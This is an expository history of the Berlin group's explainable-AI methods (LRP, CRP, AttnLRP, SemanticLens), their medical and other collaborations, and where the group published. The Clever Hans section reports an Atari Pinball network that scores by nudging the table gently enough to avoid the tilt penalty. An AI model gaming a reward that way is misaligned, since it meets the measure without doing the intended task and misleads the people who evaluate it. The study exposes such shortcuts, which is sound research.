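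The result is fairly strong because it held for all three collections and the authors had not tuned LRP's settings for the test. But all five had helped to develop LRP, and the test favours what LRP was designed to do. They conceded that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem". Squares of random colour also make a photograph unlike the network's training images, which may account for some of the fall in the score. The comparison with random order partly controls for this.

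They also compared the file sizes of the heatmaps, reasoning that a good heatmap highlights only what matters and so compresses well. On SUN397, LRP's heatmaps averaged 154 kilobytes as PNG files, against 166 for deconvolution and 183 for sensitivity analysis. This is weak evidence, because a blank heatmap would compress even better.

In a last experiment, the researchers tracked a network as it trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. The network's AOPC rose with its accuracy, so they suggested that AOPC might be used to judge a network without labelled test data, but they left this for later research.

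### A derivation for one neuron

In December 2015 Montavon and colleagues tried to derive LRP's rules from the Taylor expansion, which had worked badly on whole networks. One reason is that a deep network contains a great many interactions like the one in f(x, y) = x · y. Samek and colleagues later pointed out, in their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, that the two inputs of this function matter only jointly near the origin. No linear approximation there can therefore divide the result between them.

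Deep Taylor decomposition avoids most of this by expanding one neuron at a time. The neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise:

a(k) = max(0, Σ(i) a(i)w(ik) + b(k))

The derivation assumes that the neuron's relevance equals its output and that its bias b(k) is zero or negative. The second assumption guarantees a root point, because the neuron outputs zero if all its inputs are zero. The neuron is linear wherever it is active, so the Taylor expansion is exact if the root point is exactly where the neuron switches off. Each input's relevance is then its weight times the difference between its actual value and its value at the root point.

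The choice of root point now determines the rule. Suppose a neuron without a bias has inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 3 and −2. Its output is 6 − 2 = 4, and its relevance is also 4.

| Root point | Rule it gives | To input 1 | To input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Basic rule of 2015 | 6 | −2 |
| (1.08, 1.62), the nearest | w² rule | 2.77 | 1.23 |
| (0.67, 1) | z⁺ rule | 4 | 0 |

The w² rule, for inputs that can take any value, divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The z⁺ rule is for neurons whose inputs are never negative, as in the upper layers of a ReLU network. It finds the root point by reducing only the inputs that raise the neuron's activation, and divides relevance in proportion to their contributions. Another rule, for pixels, accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have.

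Montavon and colleagues required relevance to be conserved and never negative, which excludes the basic rule. The z⁺ rule meets both conditions. It is the 2015 α–β rule with α = 1 and β = 0, so one of the heuristic rules now had a derivation. But the z⁺ rule cannot produce the negative relevance that had made the 2015 heatmaps of digits informative.

The derivation is exact only for a network with a single layer of ReLU neurons. In deeper networks, the relevance of a neuron in a lower layer also depends on the layers above it. The group approximated this relevance as the neuron's output times a factor set by those layers, and treated the factor as constant. They also tried training a small model to predict the relevance, but wanted a method that would work on large networks without extra training.

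They tested the theory on pairs of handwritten digits. The network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Sensitivity analysis assigned a lot of relevance to the empty border, and an ordinary Taylor expansion lost much of the score. Deep Taylor decomposition conserved the score, and when it used the rule for pixels, its heatmaps covered the whole digit but were blurred.

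The authors then applied the z⁺ rule to two large ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, in which some biases are positive. They handled the positive biases by treating them as extra neurons that could absorb relevance. The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin and a motorcycle's wheels, but the authors judged them by eye, even though they cited the September study.

### Words and recurrent networks

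Extending LRP to text required little new theory at first. A network usually represents each word as a list of numbers, so a word's relevance is the sum of the relevance scores of those numbers. In 2016 Arras and colleagues applied LRP to a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic, and tested the relevance scores by deleting words instead of flipping pixels.

LRP was harder to apply to recurrent networks. The most common type at the time, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps an internal state. It controls how much of each signal enters or leaves that state by multiplying the signal by a "gate", a number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. LRP's basic rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum, but it cannot divide relevance between the two factors of a product.

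In 2017 Arras and colleagues proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. If a signal of 5 is multiplied by a gate of 0.4, the result is 2, and all of the result's relevance passes to the signal. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect by making the result smaller. The rule conserves relevance and is simple to apply, but it may give too little relevance to a word that matters mainly because it opens or closes a gate for other words.

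Because LRP had a rule for each type of layer, it could also explain models that combine different types. Samek and colleagues applied it to a model that answers questions about pictures, using an LSTM for the question and a convolutional network for the picture. LRP traces the answer back through both networks and marks the relevant words and picture region.

### The horse and the copyright tag

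Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but chose its answers by watching the questioner's body language. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (*Nature Communications*, March 2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used the horse's name for models that make correct predictions for the wrong reason. Lapuschkin and others had first reported the paper's main example in 2016.

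They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. The older type used Fisher vectors, a refinement of the bag-of-words features that the group had worked with before LRP. The other was a deep network that the researchers had adapted to the same 20 categories. In the preprint, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported these average precisions, in percent:

| Category | Fisher vectors | Deep network |
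|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 |
| Mean of all 20 | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The deep network was clearly better than the Fisher vector classifier overall but had almost no advantage on horses. LRP showed that the deep network relied on the horse and rider to recognise horses, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where some pictures had a copyright tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed it in almost a decade of using the data.

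When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because they show that the tag affected the prediction without relying on LRP.

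Many of the other horse photographs came from show-jumping events, and the classifier relied on the hurdles. It recognised boats by the water beneath them, and it mistook a shipwreck on land for an aeroplane. The researchers partly blamed the common technique of describing areas of an image separately, which lets a classifier learn that a feature matters only in one place. The Berlin group had used the same technique in its image classifiers in 2011.

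They also examined networks that played Atari games. In *Pinball*, a network scored highly without using the flippers. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball kept passing over a scoring switch, gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting. The heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers.

The researchers trained a network to play *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and saved its state after each of 200 rounds of training. Relevance moved first to the ball and soon after to the paddle. After about 40 rounds, relevance began to grow at the edges of the wall, where the network was learning to dig tunnels. Gradient maps never highlighted the tunnels.

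### Sorting heatmaps by the thousand

People had found the copyright tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is too slow for a large data set. The 2019 study therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole category into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture in the category.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, a method that works from the similarities between pairs of items.
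4. Look for a large gap in the eigenvalues, a series of numbers that the clustering produces. A large gap is a sign of well-separated groups.
5. Have a person inspect the groups.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. One contained horses with riders, and another contained hurdles and similar objects. The other two contained copyright tags, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

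SpRAy also showed that the deep network relied on a shortcut. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the missing area by repeating the pixels at the border. For photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to use to recognise them. When the researchers filled the area differently, the network's output changed strongly. They had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing this, which is the study's best argument for SpRAy.

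A person still has to name each group that SpRAy finds and decide whether the strategy is legitimate, so the SpRAy paper's claim that the method summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction" goes too far. SpRAy also treated the same tag in two positions as two strategies, which suggests that it sorts heatmaps by where the relevance is rather than by what is there.

*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a later review, describes the same problem in medical image models that rely on hospital identifiers or scanner properties, and in language models that respond to patterns in a prompt's wording.

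### Do the heatmaps depend on the model?

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that cast doubt on several heatmap methods. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and looked at whether the heatmap changed. If it stayed much the same, it could hardly be explaining what the network had learned. In 2020 Leon Sixt and colleagues extended the criticism to LRP, arguing that rules such as z⁺, which pass on only positive contributions, make the heatmap almost independent of the upper layers in a deep network. Binder and colleagues replied in 2023 that the check is unreliable. Neurons that are strongly active in the lower layers are likely to contribute strongly to the output even when the weights above them are random, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. They also showed that uninformative heatmaps could do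 well in the check. This is a good reason not to rank methods by the check, but it does not seem to refute Sixt and colleagues' mathematical argument about positive-only rules. The copyright-tag finding is less vulnerable to either criticism because the researchers confirmed it by editing the pictures.

### From where to what

A heatmap can show that a bird's head was relevant without showing whether the network responded to the colour or the shape of its eye. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by dividing the heatmap by concept. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023.

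Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) runs like LRP as far as a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all neurons there to zero except those under study, and then continues to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows only the relevance that passed through those neurons. In the small network used earlier to introduce LRP, CRP would show the messages from hidden neurons A and B as two separate heatmaps. An ordinary heatmap adds them up, which hides that input 1 counted against the prediction through B.

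In an image network, the natural unit is a channel, a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at every position in the picture. To find out what a channel represents, researchers had long collected the pictures that activate it most. In a method they called Relevance Maximization, Achtibat and colleagues instead collected the pictures for which the channel has the most relevance, because a channel can be strongly active without contributing to the prediction.

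In a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted the head. CRP showed that the most relevant feature was the dotted pattern of the plumage. The researchers acknowledged that the names of such concepts, like "dots" or "red spot", came from their own reading of the example pictures.

They also looked at four channels that all responded to buttons and keys, but whose relevance depended on the object pictured. For a remote control, the two channels that represented round buttons had positive relevance and the one for typical laptop keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost exactly reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance in either case and mattered mainly for typewriters.

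Using CRP, the researchers also found another Clever Hans case, this time in ImageNet. A widely used network partly recognised safes by a faint watermark across the picture. The researchers switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and concluded that these channels helped the prediction but did not determine it. They then searched for other categories for which the network used one of these channels, channel 361, and found watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers.

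But the same channel responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting it would remove a useful feature along with the artefact, so the paper suggested correcting the network separately for each category.

The group had rarely tested whether its explanations help people, though four of the researchers who worked on gradients had done so in 2011. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations and had to decide whether the border had affected the prediction:

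| Method | Correctly said yes | Correctly said no |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants who saw CRP explanations were significantly more accurate than those who saw any of the other four methods, including LRP. Those who saw Integrated Gradients did worst but were the most confident, at about 77%, so an explanation can make people confident without informing them. CRP received the lowest score for clarity, perhaps because it shows so much at once.

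The participants knew about the border beforehand. The study therefore shows that CRP helps people confirm a suspected artefact, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, and their central operation, attention, was another obstacle for LRP. For each word or part of a word, an attention layer computes a weighted average of information from other positions in the text. The weights also depend on the text, so attention multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, much as a gate does in an LSTM.

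In 2022 a team that included Montavon and Müller treated the attention weights as constants, much like the earlier rule for gates, so all the relevance goes to the values being averaged. AttnLRP, introduced in a 2024 paper led by Achtibat, also sends relevance through the weights. It splits the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the value. Suppose an attention layer gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two words that both carry a value of 4. The output is 4, of which the words supply 3 and 1. If the output's relevance is also 4, AttnLRP assigns 1.5 and 0.5 to the values and the same amounts to the weights.

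The relevance of the weights then passes back to the parts of the model that computed them, so AttnLRP can credit a word for directing attention elsewhere, which the simpler method can't. Splitting the relevance equally is still a convention, since nothing in a product determines how much each factor contributed.

AttnLRP needs about one backward pass, like earlier versions of LRP. This matters more for language models than it did for image classifiers, because running a language model many times with altered inputs, as some other methods do, takes a great deal of computation. Fraunhofer HHI describes LRP as efficient enough for models with billions of parameters.

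In 2025 Arras and colleagues compared LRP, including AttnLRP, with ALTI-Logit, another method that divides a transformer's output score among its inputs. They tested both on subject–verb agreement, using the language models BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", so they could check the relevances against a answer known from grammar. Photographs rarely allow such a check. However, a model might choose the right verb in some other way, and an explanation that accurately reflected this would score worse.

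Other researchers at HHI used relevance to study the parts of a language model. In 2025, Patrick Kahardipraja and colleagues looked for attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, that specialise in retrieving facts from the prompt or recalling facts from training. They then extracted "function vectors" from these heads. Adding a function vector, which is a list of numbers, to a model's internal activations can make the model carry out a task. Changing the model in this way tests the explanation, as removing the copyright tag did for the horse classifier.

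### A catalogue of neurons

CRP still requires a person to look at example pictures for each channel, and a large model has far too many channels for that. SemanticLens automates this step with a second model such as CLIP, which turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture of a dog and the word "dog" have similar lists. The group released SemanticLens in January 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it later that year.

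SemanticLens collects example pictures for each neuron, passes them through a second model and combines the results into one list of numbers for that neuron. A user can then type a word and find the neurons whose lists match it most closely. The group also used SemanticLens to label neurons automatically, compare models and check whether a skin cancer classifier relied on the features that doctors use.

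Samek compared the task to documenting the more than four million parts of an Airbus A340-600, according to Fraunhofer HHI. Engineers know what each part does, and he wanted to know the same about neurons. The comparison explains the aim well, but neurons don't come with specifications as aircraft parts do. Channel 361, for example, responded to watermarks, whiskers and spiders' webs, so it has no single function to document. SemanticLens also depends on the second model, and its labels may be wrong if that model represents a concept poorly.

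### Three periods?

In its 2025 retrospective, Fraunhofer HHI divided the history of explainable AI into three periods. The dates on which the group first released or reported its examples fit this scheme only loosely:

| Period | Examples | First public |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining individual predictions, 2012–2018 | LRP, the horse classifier | 2015, 2016 |
| Understanding the model, 2018–2023 | CRP, DRSA | 2022 |
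| Holistic understanding, since 2023 | SemanticLens | 2025 |

(DRSA, or disentangled relevant subspace analysis, is similar to CRP but looks for combinations of neurons instead of single channels.)

The periods are in the right order, but their boundaries are wrong. The first begins in 2012 because deep learning became successful then, although Müller and his colleagues had published a method for explaining individual predictions in 2009. Both examples from the second period appeared near its end. The group's main work from the start of that period, the Clever Hans study, belongs to both of the first two periods because it examined a model's behaviour across a whole data set by comparing explanations of individual predictions.

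The retrospective marks no change in 2023 either. CRP appeared in its journal that year, and SemanticLens followed two years later. In between, the group published AttnLRP, mainly to explain individual predictions by a new kind of model. The group has added new aims while keeping the old one, and each later method still has to trace a prediction back through the network or find out what a neuron does.

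The retrospective also includes Samek's forecast that, over the next ten years, explanations would become part of how people work with AI systems, letting users correct models as well as inspect them. This change had already begun by 2022, when Anders and colleagues published methods for removing Clever Hans behaviour from trained networks.

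## Who worked with the group from outside?

The Berlin group tested LRP mostly on photographs, digits and short texts, where almost anyone can judge whether a heatmap makes sense. To use LRP in medicine, the group needed partners who had the data and knew how to read them, because few people can judge a heatmap of tumour tissue. The group also worked with machine learning researchers elsewhere in Europe, and some of its members held second posts in Asia or at Google.

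### Frederick Klauschen and the Charité

Klauschen was the only pathologist among the six authors of the 2015 paper. He had studied both physics and medicine and was already interested in computer-assisted diagnosis during his residency, according to BIH Digital Health Accelerator's *Precise diagnostics with AI* (2020). (The accelerator belongs to the Berlin Institute of Health and helps medical researchers turn their work into products.)

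Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. Klauschen thought they were good at recognising abnormal cells but less good at estimating quantities, such as the percentage of a sample that was tumour. Software could do the counting, provided a pathologist could check what it had counted.

His work with Müller's group began before LRP. BIH Digital Health Accelerator's *Aignostics raises €5m Seed Round to advance AI-powered pathology* (2020) dates their first patent in machine learning for pathology to 2011. This may be the bag-of-words application declared in the 2015 paper. If so, the needs of pathologists may have helped prompt LRP.

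Klauschen became a professor at the Charité in 2016 and deputy director of its pathology institute in 2019. In 2021 he moved to Munich to head the pathology institute at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU), according to the German Pathological Society's *Frederick Klauschen CV 2022* (2022). He became a BIFOLD fellow the same year, and BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Frederick Klauschen* also lists him as leader of a research group at the Charité.

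The collaboration continued after the move. LMU München's page *Prof. Dr. Frederick Klauschen* lists a January 2025 paper in *Nature Cancer* that applies explainable AI to the outcomes of cancer treatment, with Montavon and Müller among its authors. Klauschen and Müller also co-wrote a lung cancer study published in *Nature Communications* in November 2025.

### Checking heatmaps cell by cell

Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) tested LRP on tissue images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection, in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*. The eight authors included Klauschen, Müller, Samek, Lapuschkin and, as last author, Binder.

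A pathologist marked areas of healthy and cancerous tissue, and the researchers cut these into patches of 200 × 200 pixels. For each type of cancer, they used the patches to further train a separate copy of GoogLeNet, an image network already trained on ordinary photographs. They set aside data from a fifth of the patients for testing.

| Cancer | Patients | Patches | F1 score | Cells labelled for the check |
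|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin melanoma | 38 | 26,746 | 0.87 | 3,961 |
| Breast | 72 | 2,748 | 0.95 | 1,803 |
| Lung | 39 | 13,165 | 0.90 | 2,722 |

The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. But a network could classify patches well without using the cancer cells. To check for this, a pathologist on the team labelled the individual cells in five larger tiles for each cancer. The researchers then averaged the positive relevance in a small circle around each cell.

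They compared the cells' scores using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen cancer cell scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A random heatmap has an AUC of 0.5, and all three networks were clearly above this. The relevance fell mainly on the cells' nuclei and the material around them, which fits what pathologists know about cancer cells.

The melanoma network performed worse than the others. Two of its five tiles contained lymphocytes, immune cells that had moved into the tumour, and the network gave these a little positive relevance too. Without those tiles, its AUC was 0.94. This indicates that the lymphocytes caused the errors, but 0.94 is not a fair estimate of the network's performance on new tissue, where lymphocytes are common.

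The check was much stricter than looking at a few heatmaps. But the pathologist belonged to the team, and left out cells that were hard to identify, which may have made the test easier than real diagnosis. The check also assumed that a good network relies on every cancer cell, and it ignored relevance in the surrounding tissue, although the authors acknowledged that this tissue can matter to a diagnosis.

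The researchers also gave networks faulty training data to see whether the heatmaps would reveal the fault. In one experiment they put a 5 × 5 pixel square in the corner of every cancer patch. The square covered less than 0.1% of the patch and was sometimes barely visible. The test patches had the same square, so the network classified them all correctly, but the heatmaps showed that it was relying on the square and not on the tissue.

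In another experiment, the label of each patch depended only on the cell at its centre. The network learned to concentrate on the centre and sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. A second network trained on randomly shifted crops of the same patches had a 5% better AUC.

For the last fault, the researchers removed all examples of necrosis, or dead tissue, from the melanoma training data, as a human annotator might if it seemed irrelevant to the task. The network then treated about half of the necrotic regions in the test tiles as evidence of cancer. A hospital could use such a heatmap to identify which kinds of tissue its training data lacks, without first labelling a large new test set.

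All three faults were planted, so the researchers knew what to look for. In a hospital, someone would have to notice an unfamiliar pattern and work out whether it was a fault or a real sign of disease.

The experiments also bear on a criticism Sixt and colleagues published the same year, that positive-only rules such as the z⁺ rule ignore a network's upper layers. Hägele and colleagues used the z⁺ rule for every convolutional layer and the ε rule only for the last layer. Their heatmaps still changed markedly when they changed the training data, so the heatmaps depended on what the network had learned. But retraining alters the lower layers as well as the upper ones, so this result doesn't refute the criticism.

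Hägele and colleagues expected any method with sufficiently fine heatmaps to find these faults, not only LRP. They compared LRP with Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps were too coarse to pick out single cells.

### Aignostics

Klauschen, Viktor Matyas and Maximilian Alber founded Aignostics, a Berlin pathology company, in 2020. The BIH Digital Health Accelerator's article *aignostics* says they founded it "in cooperation with" Müller, and another of the accelerator's articles calls him a co-founder. Alber, who became chief technology officer, had finished his doctorate under Müller the year before.

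Aignostics gives its founding date as 2018 in one announcement and 2020 in another. The project joined the accelerator in early 2018 and became a company two years later, so 2020 is the better date. The company calls itself a spin-off of the Charité. Fraunhofer HHI called it a BIFOLD spin-off in 2025, although the project started before BIFOLD existed.

The accelerator describes LRP as Aignostics' patented explainable AI. Fraunhofer and TU Berlin filed the patent, so the company presumably needed an agreement with them. The founders proposed that pathologists use LRP's heatmaps to check whether the software had classified a sample for plausible reasons. They also proposed training a network on tissue from patients who did and did not respond to a drug. The heatmaps might then show which tissue features predict a response, and a drug company could use those features to choose patients for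 treatment.

In April 2020 Aignostics had twelve employees. Klauschen said he used the software every day at the Charité, though it was still being certified for wider use. That August the company raised 5 million euros from investors led by the venture fund of Boehringer Ingelheim, a German drug company, and it later grew to more than 100 employees. The accelerator claims that the software is faster and more accurate than manual analysis but gives no figures, so the claim is best treated as advertising.

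In January 2026, Aignostics announced a rather different product, Atlas 2 (Aignostics, 2026). It is a foundation model, a large general model on which developers can build many applications. Aignostics worked with the Charité, LMU and the Mayo Clinic to train it on more than 5 million slide images. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has also invested in the company.

In September, Aignostics (2026) released PathoSearch, which uses Atlas 2 to find similar cases. A pathologist submits a picture of puzzling tissue, and the program returns cases that pathologists have already diagnosed, from a collection of over 310,000 slide images. The company offers it only for research, not for diagnosis.

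Neither announcement mentions LRP. PathoSearch lets users inspect the evidence by showing them comparable cases instead of marking the relevant pixels. Katja Hansen and her colleagues in Berlin tried a similar idea in 2011 by showing chemists the training examples behind each prediction. Aignostics is good evidence that the Berlin group's people and ideas could produce a lasting company, but weaker evidence that customers will pay for LRP itself.

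### How people walk and how brains age

Fabian Horst and Wolfgang Schöllhorn, sports scientists at the University of Mainz, brought the group a different kind of data, on how people walk. They worked with Samek and Müller to find out what makes a person's walk recognisable in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019).

Fifty-seven healthy adults each walked barefoot along a ten-metre path twenty times. Ten infrared cameras tracked 62 markers on their bodies, and two plates in the floor measured the force of each step. The researchers then trained several models to identify the walker from a single stride, and used LRP to show which joint or force mattered at which moment.

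Conventional gait analysis often reduces a stride to a few numbers the analyst picks in advance, such as its length or the knee's range of movement. LRP could assign relevance to the whole course of the movement. One participant was recognisable by how the ankle extended just before the foot left the ground. For another, the model relied mainly on the ankle as the leg swung forward. Relevance often fell on the left and right sides at the same moment, which suggests that the models used the symmetry or asymmetry of a person's walk.

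The researchers had no answer key for what makes a walk unique, and they didn't ask outside clinicians to rate the explanations. They tested instead whether the explanations were consistent. These are the results for the force data:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity to noise | Variation in relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network | 95.4 | 45.6 | 4.31 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100.0 | 18.6 | 0.31 |
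| Large fully connected network | 98.8 | 16.7 | 0.63 |
| Convolutional network | 99.1 | 18.2 | 0.30 |

Sensitivity to noise measures how far accuracy fell as the researchers disturbed more of the input. The last column shows how much the relevance of each input varied across one person's twenty walks, relative to its typical size. Lower is better in both columns.

The models mostly used similar features for a given person, and for three of the four, the explanations were fairly stable from one walk to the next. But these consistent explanations could still be misleading, because all twenty walks took place in one session. The models could in principle have used something specific to that day, such as exactly where the assessor had placed the markers. This is less worrying because an earlier study by Horst and his Mainz colleagues found that individual gait patterns persisted for a year.

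Horst and colleagues found that the linear support vector machine was the most accurate model and about as robust as the best deep networks. These results only weakly support their conclusion that deep networks had considerable advantages over linear models. A linear model also needs no special explanation method. For this task, LRP was useful mainly for comparing different models in the same terms.

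The participants were young and healthy, so the study could not show that LRP helps with diagnosis. Slijepcevic and colleagues (2022), including Horst and Samek, later applied LRP to data from patients with gait disorders and asked two clinical experts to assess the explanations. *Interpretable deep learning for the remote characterisation of ambulation in multiple sclerosis*, which analyses patients' walking from smartphone data, cites the Mainz study as evidence that LRP can identify the characteristic parts of a person's gait.

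Lapuschkin, Samek and Müller also worked with brain researchers, including Arno Villringer and Veronica Witte of the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. Hofmann and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks to estimate age from the brain scans of 2,637 people aged 18 to 82. The estimates were off by less than four years on average, according to the abstract on Google Research's site. The heatmaps highlighted enlarged fluid-filled spaces, damage to the white matter and shrinkage throughout the brain. Doctors already associated these changes with ageing, so the result is reassuring about the networks, but doctors learned little new from it about which parts of the brain change.

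### Machine learning partners in Europe

The group's ties to other machine learning researchers were usually narrower than its partnership with Klauschen. Lars Kai Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark co-authored the 2011 paper on sensitivity maps. Like Müller, he had worked on brain data and kernel methods.

Andrea Vedaldi of Oxford had helped develop the 2013 gradient method that Bach and colleagues criticised in the LRP paper, but he later worked with the Berlin group. In December 2017, he and Hansen joined Müller, Samek and Montavon in organising a workshop on explaining deep learning at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, held that year in California. The same five people then edited a book on explainable AI, published in 2019. They worked together on building the field more than on developing LRP, and this placed the Berlin group alongside researchers who preferred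 other methods.

Sepp Hochreiter of Johannes Kepler University Linz, who invented the LSTM with Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s, contributed directly to LRP. The method depends on a model's internal structure, so it was useful for the group to work with someone who had designed the LSTM. He and several Linz colleagues joined Arras and others in writing the 2019 chapter on explaining LSTMs. Arras had already published a rule for the LSTM's gates in 2017. The chapter set that rule in a broader theory and examined how changes to the LSTM's design could make its predictions easier to explain.

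Samek and Przemyslaw Biecek of Warsaw wrote a position paper on the purpose of explainable AI, *Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024). They distinguished explanations meant to serve the people affected by a model from those that help researchers find its faults, and argued that the second kind deserved more attention. This fits the Berlin group's record, since its best-known results exposed faults in models, such as the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag. According to Fraunhofer HHI, Samek also sits on the advisory boards of two institutions with links to Warsaw, the IDEAS Research Institute and the Center for Credible Artificial Intelligence.

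### Korea, Singapore and Google

Müller has been a Distinguished Professor at Korea University in Seoul since 2012, three years before the LRP paper. His post is in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Engineering, which is closer to his work on brain–computer interfaces than to his work on explanation. The pathology and gait studies both list the university as an affiliation, probably only because Müller was an author. The post brought Korean grants, but a Korean team that developed LRP with him is harder to find.

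The link with Singapore also depended on one person, Binder, but it produced more research on explanation because he kept working on the subject after he moved there. That research included his papers with Jiamei Sun. The Singapore University of Technology and Design was still among the affiliations on the 2020 pathology study.

Müller spent two sabbaticals at Google, in 2020–21 and 2024–25. Google Research also lists ten papers by him from 2022 and 2023, five about explanation and the rest mainly about chemistry and brain signals. He may have kept some affiliation in those years, or the dates may reflect the time it takes to publish.

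Two of the five extend LRP to graph neural networks, which make predictions about things with connected parts, such as molecules. A prediction can depend on how several connections work together, and scoring each atom separately would miss these joint effects. Schnake and colleagues (2022) assigned relevance to "walks", the paths information takes from one part of the graph to the next as it passes through the layers. The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. Xiong and colleagues (2022) found a way to compute the relevance of a whole section of the graph without going through each walk, so the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

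Both papers came from Müller's colleagues in Berlin, including Montavon and Shinichi Nakajima. The papers show that Müller kept working on LRP during his years of contact with Google, but not that Google's researchers adopted it.

On this evidence, the group does its research in Europe, mainly in Germany. The pathologists, sports scientists and brain researchers who supplied its medical data mostly worked in Germany, and its main academic partners were in Denmark, Britain, Austria and Poland. Its ties to Asia and Google came largely from posts held by two members. The exception is Aignostics, which has an office in New York and developed its main model with an American partner.

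### Auditors and standards

Samek also worked with people who might have to inspect AI systems. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the association of the TÜV inspection companies and Fraunhofer HHI published two white papers after joint workshops. The TÜV companies test cars, lifts and industrial machinery, so they have experience deciding whether a product is safe enough to use.

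The first white paper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2021), treated explanation as one of several tools for auditors, alongside mathematical verification and tests of how well a system withstands attacks. It proposed starting with a few safety-critical uses, finding out which tools worked for each, and only then writing technical guidelines and standards. It did not recommend a single explanation method for every system. This caution was sensible because researchers still disagreed about how to tell a good heatmap from a bad one. The second, in 2022, proposed a matrix for rating how ready an AI system is for certification at each stage of its life, from planning to operation.

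No binding rule clearly adopted the white papers' advice on explanation. The closest candidate is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. But the European Commission had included this requirement in its draft of April 2021, a month before the first white paper came out. The Act also doesn't prescribe an explanation method, so a company could comply without using LRP.

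Samek has had a more direct influence on standards through his department's work on compressing neural networks.

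## Where did the group publish, and how did its methods spread?

Machine learning researchers usually send their best work to conferences rather than journals. The most competitive general conferences are ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), which review full papers and reject most of them. The Berlin group published much of its early research on explanation in journals. Samek had no paper on explanation in the main programme at any of the three conferences until 2024, according to the publication list on his Fraunhofer HHI page.

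### Counting the papers

Samek's list runs to mid-2026, and he co-wrote most of the main LRP papers, so it can represent the group's output. The count below includes papers mainly about explaining a model, or about testing or using such explanations, judging by their titles and by how Samek groups them. It leaves out preprints and workshop papers, because many of them later appeared elsewhere in full. It also leaves out conferences in neighbouring fields, such as computer vision. Borderline cases could change the journal figures by one or two.

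| Venue | 2015–2018 | 2019–2022 | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Signal-processing conferences | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Book chapters | 0 | 9 | 3 |

A single author's publication list gives a slanted picture of a group, and Samek's favours HHI over TU Berlin. The bibliography of Zennit, one of the group's software packages, includes a NeurIPS 2019 paper by Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski, Müller and others on how explanations can be manipulated. Samek was not an author, so the zero for 2019–2022 is true of him but not of the group. *Towards explaining anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2020), also written without Samek, appeared in *Pattern Recognition* and would have added to the journal count.

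The list also includes papers on which Samek was the only member of the Berlin group. Explanation is a minority of his work, the subject of 41 of the 108 journal articles he has listed since 2015.

### Did the group move from journals to conferences?

The journals changed more than the totals suggest:

| Journal | 2015–2018 | 2019–2022 | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLOS ONE* | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| *Pattern Recognition* | 1 | 1 | 2 |
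| *Digital Signal Processing* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
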